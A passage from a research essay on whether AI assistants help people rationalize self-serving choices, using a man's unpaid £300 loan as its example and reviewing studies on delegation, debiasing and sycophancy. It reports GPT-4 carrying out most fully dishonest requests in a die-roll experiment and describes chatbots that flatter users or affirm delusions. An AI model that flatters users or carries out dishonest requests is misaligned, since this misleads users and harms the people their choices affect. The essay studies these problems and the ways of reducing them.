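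The effect was much weaker when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. About a quarter requested some cheating, and they didn't clearly request more from an AI than from a human agent. However, GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while people carried out 42%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. Human agents therefore prevented some of the cheating by refusing to take part.

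Even a trivial role for AI may make it easier to be selfish. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked people to divide $10 with a stranger and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others.

People who already planned to give little might have been more likely to bring in the AI, in which case it didn't cause their selfishness. But participants with more prosocial values were more likely to involve it, and we would normally expect them to give more. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that these people gain more from sharing the responsibility because they would otherwise feel worse about being selfish. An experiment that randomly assigned ChatGPT to handle some people's transfers would better test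 whether using it makes people more selfish.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) studied a choice from which participants could not gain money. They could give $5 to provide a mosquito net for one child, give $7 to provide vitamin A for seven children, or delegate the decision. In a study of 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

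People also gave different reasons for delegating to an AI than to a person. In the student study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 27 people delegated to a person, so these percentages are rough, but they fit the idea that an AI's supposed expertise gives people a more respectable reason for avoiding a difficult choice.

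To test whether people adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves, Hüholt and Szech made the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People therefore thought slightly better of AI when a favourable opinion could help them justify avoiding a real decision. A real donation might also have made people think harder about what an AI could do, but existing differences in attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the effect because the conditions were assigned at random.

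### Do other people accept the excuse?

Selfish advice can also make other people more lenient toward someone who acts selfishly. In an experiment with real money, participants could punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving selfish advice, prosocial advice or no advice (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*). Compared with no advice, participants punished less harshly after selfish advice and more harshly after prosocial advice.

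The punishment did not detectably depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, even though participants held people more responsible for a selfish choice when they had followed an AI. If the man's friend reacted as the participants did, she might be a little more forgiving after he told her that a chatbot had advised him to keep the £300. She would probably be angrier if she found out it had told him to pay. That gives someone who wants to keep the money a reason to avoid asking for advice he might not like, or to keep asking until an assistant agrees with him.

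## Ways of assisting reasoning that may limit rationalization

A single good answer may not achieve much if a user can keep asking until an assistant agrees with him. Changing how he thinks about the question might work better. Psychologists tested several ways of doing this long before chatbots existed, mostly by getting people to consider a view other than their own. Some of these methods reduced bias considerably, at least in the laboratory, but researchers have only begun to test similar methods with AI.

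### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the simplest way to make people fairer, telling them to be fair, with asking them to consider the opposite of what they believed. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who reads a study finding that it deters murder could ask whether the study would seem as convincing if it had found the reverse.

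Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. One tested how people evaluate new evidence on a social issue, and the other how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers got people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. This corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them probably doesn't explain the difference.

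An assistant could use either method, by asking the man to think of his friend's side or describing it for him. But the results may not apply to him, because he has £300 at stake and the participants in these experiments had only an opinion to defend.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a similar procedure on people with a stake in the outcome. They gave 98 business students the mock trial from Loewenstein and Babcock's earlier experiments, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Students were paired as opposing sides and had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the amount a judge had already awarded applied. The results counted towards their course grades.

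Before negotiating, half the students read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and so tend to get a worse ruling from the judge than they expect. These students then listed the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
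| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list changed what people did as well as what they believed, which makes this one of the more encouraging results on bias. But the experiment had only 49 pairs, and the published standard errors are consistent with the list narrowing the gap in predictions by anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000.

The instructions also told students which way their predictions were likely to be wrong, so some may have adjusted their numbers without reconsidering the case. But in the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped on its own. Those who learned about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So an assistant that only warns the man about self-serving bias will probably not help him much.

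Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. They asked each student to predict the judge's award and, separately, to say what settlement would be fair. These are the gaps between the two sides:

| What the students estimated | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
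|---|---|---|
| The judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| A fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

(A negative gap means that the motorcyclist's lawyers predicted a lower award than the driver's lawyers did.)

The list removed the bias in students' predictions, which had been only marginally significant, but hardly affected what they thought was fair. A student could accept that the judge would probably rule against her client and still think the ruling unjust. Similarly, an assistant might convince the man that most people would tell him to pay, while he still feels entitled to the money.

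The method may also not work outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky note that another team found no such benefit when practising lawyers assessed their real cases, and suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to influence. Jeklic's research also found that lawyers' bias was hard to correct, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The man's debt is more like a real case than a classroom exercise, because he has spent eighteen months getting used to his version of it.

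### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Even a selfish person would then have a reason to choose fairly. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this idea into an exercise for individual decisions.

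Participants considering the footbridge dilemma first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Pushing the man off the footbridge to save the other five would give them a 5 in 6 chance of surviving, compared with 1 in 6 if nobody pushed him. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they were more likely to approve of pushing him than people who had not done the exercise.

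The exercise also affected how people chose between giving $200 to a charity in India and giving it to one in the United States. According to Marketplace (2020), participants imagined having a two in three chance of being an Indian who would benefit and a one in three chance of being an American who would. They were then more likely to choose the Indian charity than people who hadn't done the exercise.

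These effects could have come from doing the arithmetic or imagining other people's positions, rather than from being impartial. The earlier team checked this in an experiment with 735 people, which Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) describe in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*. Participants considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. Some imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others did the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance. Those with equal odds were more likely to approve of saving the nine. This suggests that impartiality matters, although the unequal odds may also have encouraged the comparison group to side with the passenger.

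The 2021 experiments tested whether the veil could reduce self-serving bias. Participants considered whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a 65-year-old who had arrived first or to a 25-year-old who had arrived moments later. Whichever patient survived would live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect these extra years of life:

- if the older patient gets the ventilator, 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 years
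- if the younger patient gets it, 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 years

Without the exercise, older participants tended to oppose saving the younger patient. After it, they favoured doing so, and the self-serving bias disappeared. This result appeared in a study of 414 people and again in one of 1,276. That is fairly solid evidence about judgments, but neither study tested whether people would actually give up a ventilator.

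The veil is less helpful with the £300. Suppose the man imagines he has an equal chance of being himself or his friend. Repayment only moves money from one to the other, so on average he neither gains nor loses. But he earns less than she does, so the money may matter more to him, and the exercise could favour keeping it. If he instead asks what rule he would want for loans between friends, without knowing whether he would be lending or borrowing, he would probably want borrowers to repay, since otherwise few people would lend. An assistant that suggests the exercise has to decide how to set it up, and that decision can determine the result.

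### Answering to an audience

People may also think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this kind of accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views and don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

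In an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, people who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know, and had no earlier position to defend, thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

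A chatbot that usually agrees with its users is a poor audience for their reasoning, because they can expect approval without criticising themselves first. An assistant could withhold its opinion until the user has explained his reasons. But a man who has gone eighteen months without repaying a loan already has that delay to defend, so he might just prepare a better defence. The same assistant might be more useful to someone who has just borrowed money and is deciding when to pay it back.

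Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say they think. For example, the man could write a fair-minded account of the loan for an assistant and still keep the £300.

### Chatbots that challenge and question

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about the research, reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot produced much the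 same results as the validating one.

The default condition is useful because it shows how an assistant behaves without special instructions. But people may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and those who write longer replies to a critical chatbot may only be defending themselves. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

Another approach is for the AI to ask questions instead of disagreeing. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two preregistered experiments in which 5,000 people discussed contentious US policies. Some talked to a "Socratic" AI. For comparison, others wrote down their reflections, used an AI that helped them regulate their emotions, or used one that only corrected their grammar. Among people with extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health, the Socratic AI moderated those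 views more than the alternatives did.

The second experiment compared the Socratic AI only with grammar correction, on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the effect extended beyond their self-reported opinions.

This is surprising, because the AI asked people for arguments that supported their position, and debaters who prepared a case for their side became more convinced of it. The conversations suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, though their arguments did not improve. Perhaps wanting to win kept the debaters from doing the same, or perhaps explaining a view to a neutral listener makes its gaps easier to notice.

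The results are promising, but they may not apply to someone like the man with the debt. The effects were concentrated among people who began with little confidence in their position, and he may be quite sure of his. Only some of the effects remained after a month, and little changed on issues that people hadn't discussed. A more moderate opinion also isn't necessarily better. If one person thinks the man should repay the whole debt and another thinks he should repay nothing, a compromise of £150 is moderate but would still leave the friend short.

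AI questioning may also affect people's attitudes more generally. In a randomised experiment with 400 people, an AI taught participants about intellectual humility, which involves recognising that your beliefs might be wrong, and then asked them to apply it to situations from their own lives. They became more intellectually humble than people who spent the same amount of time on another activity, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. However, someone could become more intellectually humble without acting more ethically, for example by admitting that he might be wrong about a debt but still not paying it.

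### Changing the model's instructions

Developers can also try to make the assistant less agreeable and leave the reasoning to the user. Lee reports that de la Rosa and Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user reduced the number of replies affirming the delusions by 73.8%. Having the models also check their own answers increased the reduction to 77%.

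Delusions are a relatively easy case, because the model should nearly always avoid affirming them. Personal conflicts are harder because the user may be right. When Kim and Flanigan instructed models to judge independently, the models resisted helpful moral pressure as well as misleading pressure.

Users can give such instructions themselves. *SyPS* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects sycophancy, includes a request for the model to make its own judgment rather than follow the user's perspective. The request doesn't include describing how things look to the other person. There seems to be no published test of whether requesting that description improves how users treat the people in their lives.

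*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to change the model through training instead. The researchers used existing advice questions and Reddit conflicts, and compared the results with the judgments of Reddit users and other people. They collected no new data from human participants, so the research can show whether a model's replies become less sycophantic but not how people respond to them.

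### Proposals for an artificial moral adviser

In 2018, before large language models became popular, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would know the user's own moral principles and work out what they imply in a particular case. They based it partly on the idea of an ideal observer, someone who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. People lack the time and detachment to be one, but an AI could gather more of the facts and would have no stake in the result.

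If the man had told this adviser in advance that he believes in keeping promises, it could point out that keeping the £300 conflicts with that belief. This would make it harder for him to choose a convenient standard afterwards. But the quality of the advice would depend on the principles he gave it. If he had told it that "small debts between friends don't matter", it would help him apply that principle consistently.

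Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020 because they worried that users who receive recommendations would remain too passive and might never examine the values they started with. Their assistant would instead ask for reasons, supply relevant facts, clarify concepts and point out faulty logic, leaving the conclusion to the user. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), Jon Rueda, who studies the ethics of new technologies, calls this a procedural approach, in which the assistant would show users the weak points in their arguments without telling them what is right or wrong.

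That distinction is less clear in practice. Asking "What would your friend say if you asked her about the money?" suggests that her opinion matters. "Can you really afford to pay?" would be just as Socratic in form but would lead him toward a different conclusion. Lara and Deckers' proposal therefore depends a great deal on who chooses the questions.

### What developers ask of their models

The written rules for today's assistants combine parts of both proposals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to avoid flattery, to be honest when the truth is unwelcome, and to volunteer information the user would probably want. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical advice. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also discourages sycophancy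 and preaching. It describes a good assistant as a sounding board and asks for balanced treatment of contested questions.

These rules don't specify what a model should tell the man. Anthropic's constitution doesn't treat a one-sided list as dishonest if the user asked for one, because the model isn't claiming to believe it. The model must still judge whether reminding him that he promised to pay would be useful information or an unwanted lecture. The rules also describe what developers want models to do, and the audits show that actual replies often fall short.

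### Four replies to the same request

Suppose the man asks an assistant for reasons not to repay his friend. It could give him the one-sided list he asked for, but the evidence on such lists is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their initial leaning when an AI gave them mostly reasons for it, but in the die-roll experiment, advice to lie made people lie more. The list is probably riskier if he uses it to write a message to his friend, because the debaters persuaded themselves while preparing to persuade others.

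The assistant could instead give a verdict, for example that he should pay because he promised to. Experiments suggest that this would affect his judgment. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people were more willing to repair a relationship after talking to a disapproving model than after talking to an affirming one. But people often follow a recommendation whether or not it comes with reasons, so a mistaken verdict could influence him just as much. A verdict might also change what he thinks without changing what he does. Maier and colleagues found that ordinary chatbot advice had no detectable effect on donations, although their chatbot never openly challenged anyone.

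A two-sided answer would give him the reasons he asked for along with the promise, the dinners his friend bought, and the possibility that she is too embarrassed to ask. This resembles the materials that Lord and colleagues used to make the opposite view easier to notice. In the simple search model, too, objections that applied to the whole case made an excuse much less likely to survive. However, hearing the other side did little to change debaters' beliefs, and listing weaknesses didn't change what law students thought was fair. No experiment appears to have tested whether two-sided answers from an AI make people more likely to pay what they owe.

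The last option is to ask about the friend's view. For instance, the assistant could ask whether she thinks of the money as a loan or a gift, and what he would expect if he had lent it to her. This is promising because affirming replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and the Socratic AI seemed to work by getting people to consider other perspectives. But Huang and colleagues report that ordinary perspective-taking couldn't explain the effect of their veil exercise, so imagining the friend's view may be less effective than imagining that he could have been in her place. No trial has tested whether such questions change what people do about a debt.

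He might also answer the questions conveniently, by deciding that she has forgotten about the money. The assistant could then suggest that he ask her. Her answer would replace his guess, and he would find it harder to keep treating her silence as permission.

It would be sensible for the AI to first ask the user for the weakest points in his own case, as Babcock and colleagues did, and then mention anything important he left out. The user would have to do some of the work, but the AI's additions would keep an incomplete list from leaving him with a false impression. This is a guess from separate findings, since nobody has tested the two steps together.

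### Objections to an assistant that pushes back

An adult who asks for three reasons may resent a discussion of his character. He is entitled to make his own decisions, and the assistant knows very little about his life. This charge of paternalism has some force when a decision mainly affects the user, but less when someone else stands to lose £300, because the assistant is then drawing attention to her interests rather than protecting him from himself. The assistant can also give him the list and add one question, which he is free to ignore. In *Beyond argumentation*, people who talked to the Socratic AI felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, although people who volunteer for a study of deliberation may be more patient with questions than someone who wants a quick answer.

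Presenting two sides can also create a false balance. Five reasons for paying a debt and five for keeping the money might make the two sides look equally strong when they aren't. An assistant can reduce this problem by saying which considerations seem strongest and which facts would change its answer. It is harder to avoid making someone doubt a judgment that was right. The woman whose former partner demands money she never borrowed doesn't need to list the weaknesses in her case. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that some of their students may have been too ready to see the other side. Procedures for reducing self-serving bias assume that people favour themselves, so they could harm people who habitually blame themselves.

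Any standard for good advice also reflects somebody's values. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* acknowledges that it is an open question whose judgments an assistant should match, and that the answer probably depends on the situation. One possible answer, discussed in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, is a proposal by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, that people choose principles for AI without knowing how those principles would affect them personally. This could stop groups from choosing rules that favour themselves, but people may still disagree about how much risk to accept or how much weight to give to promises. An assistant can at least state its assumptions, for example that it is treating the £300 as a loan because he called it one.

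Rueda worries that people who defer to AI on ethical decisions will, over time, lose some of their ability to make them. The closest evidence comes from a four-week study of factual judgments, described by the MIT Media Lab. AI helped people judge whether news items were real, but by the fourth week, their unaided judgments after using it were worse than at the start, mainly because they missed more fake items. Moral judgment might decline in the same way, or it might not, because people get much of their practice from dealing with one another. An assistant that asks for users' reasons should leave them with more practice than one that gives a verdict, but finding out whether this makes any difference would take a study lasting months.

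The commercial objection may be the hardest to answer. People rate affirming replies more highly, and Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them. A company that makes its assistant more critical could lose users to a more agreeable competitor, where they would hear no objections at all. However, the newsletter *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which people said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. They may want this in general but not when they are upset with a friend. Their opinion of a critical assistant could also improve over time if its advice turned out well, which an experiment with one conversation can't measure.

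Lee proposes that companies let users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, but have it avoid easy agreement by default when a conversation involves a decision. The default matters because someone looking for an excuse has little reason to turn on a setting that would make one harder to find. In a Korean survey that Lee cites, 17.8% of the 449 people who had used AI for psychological support in the past month said they had followed its advice in making a major decision, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship.
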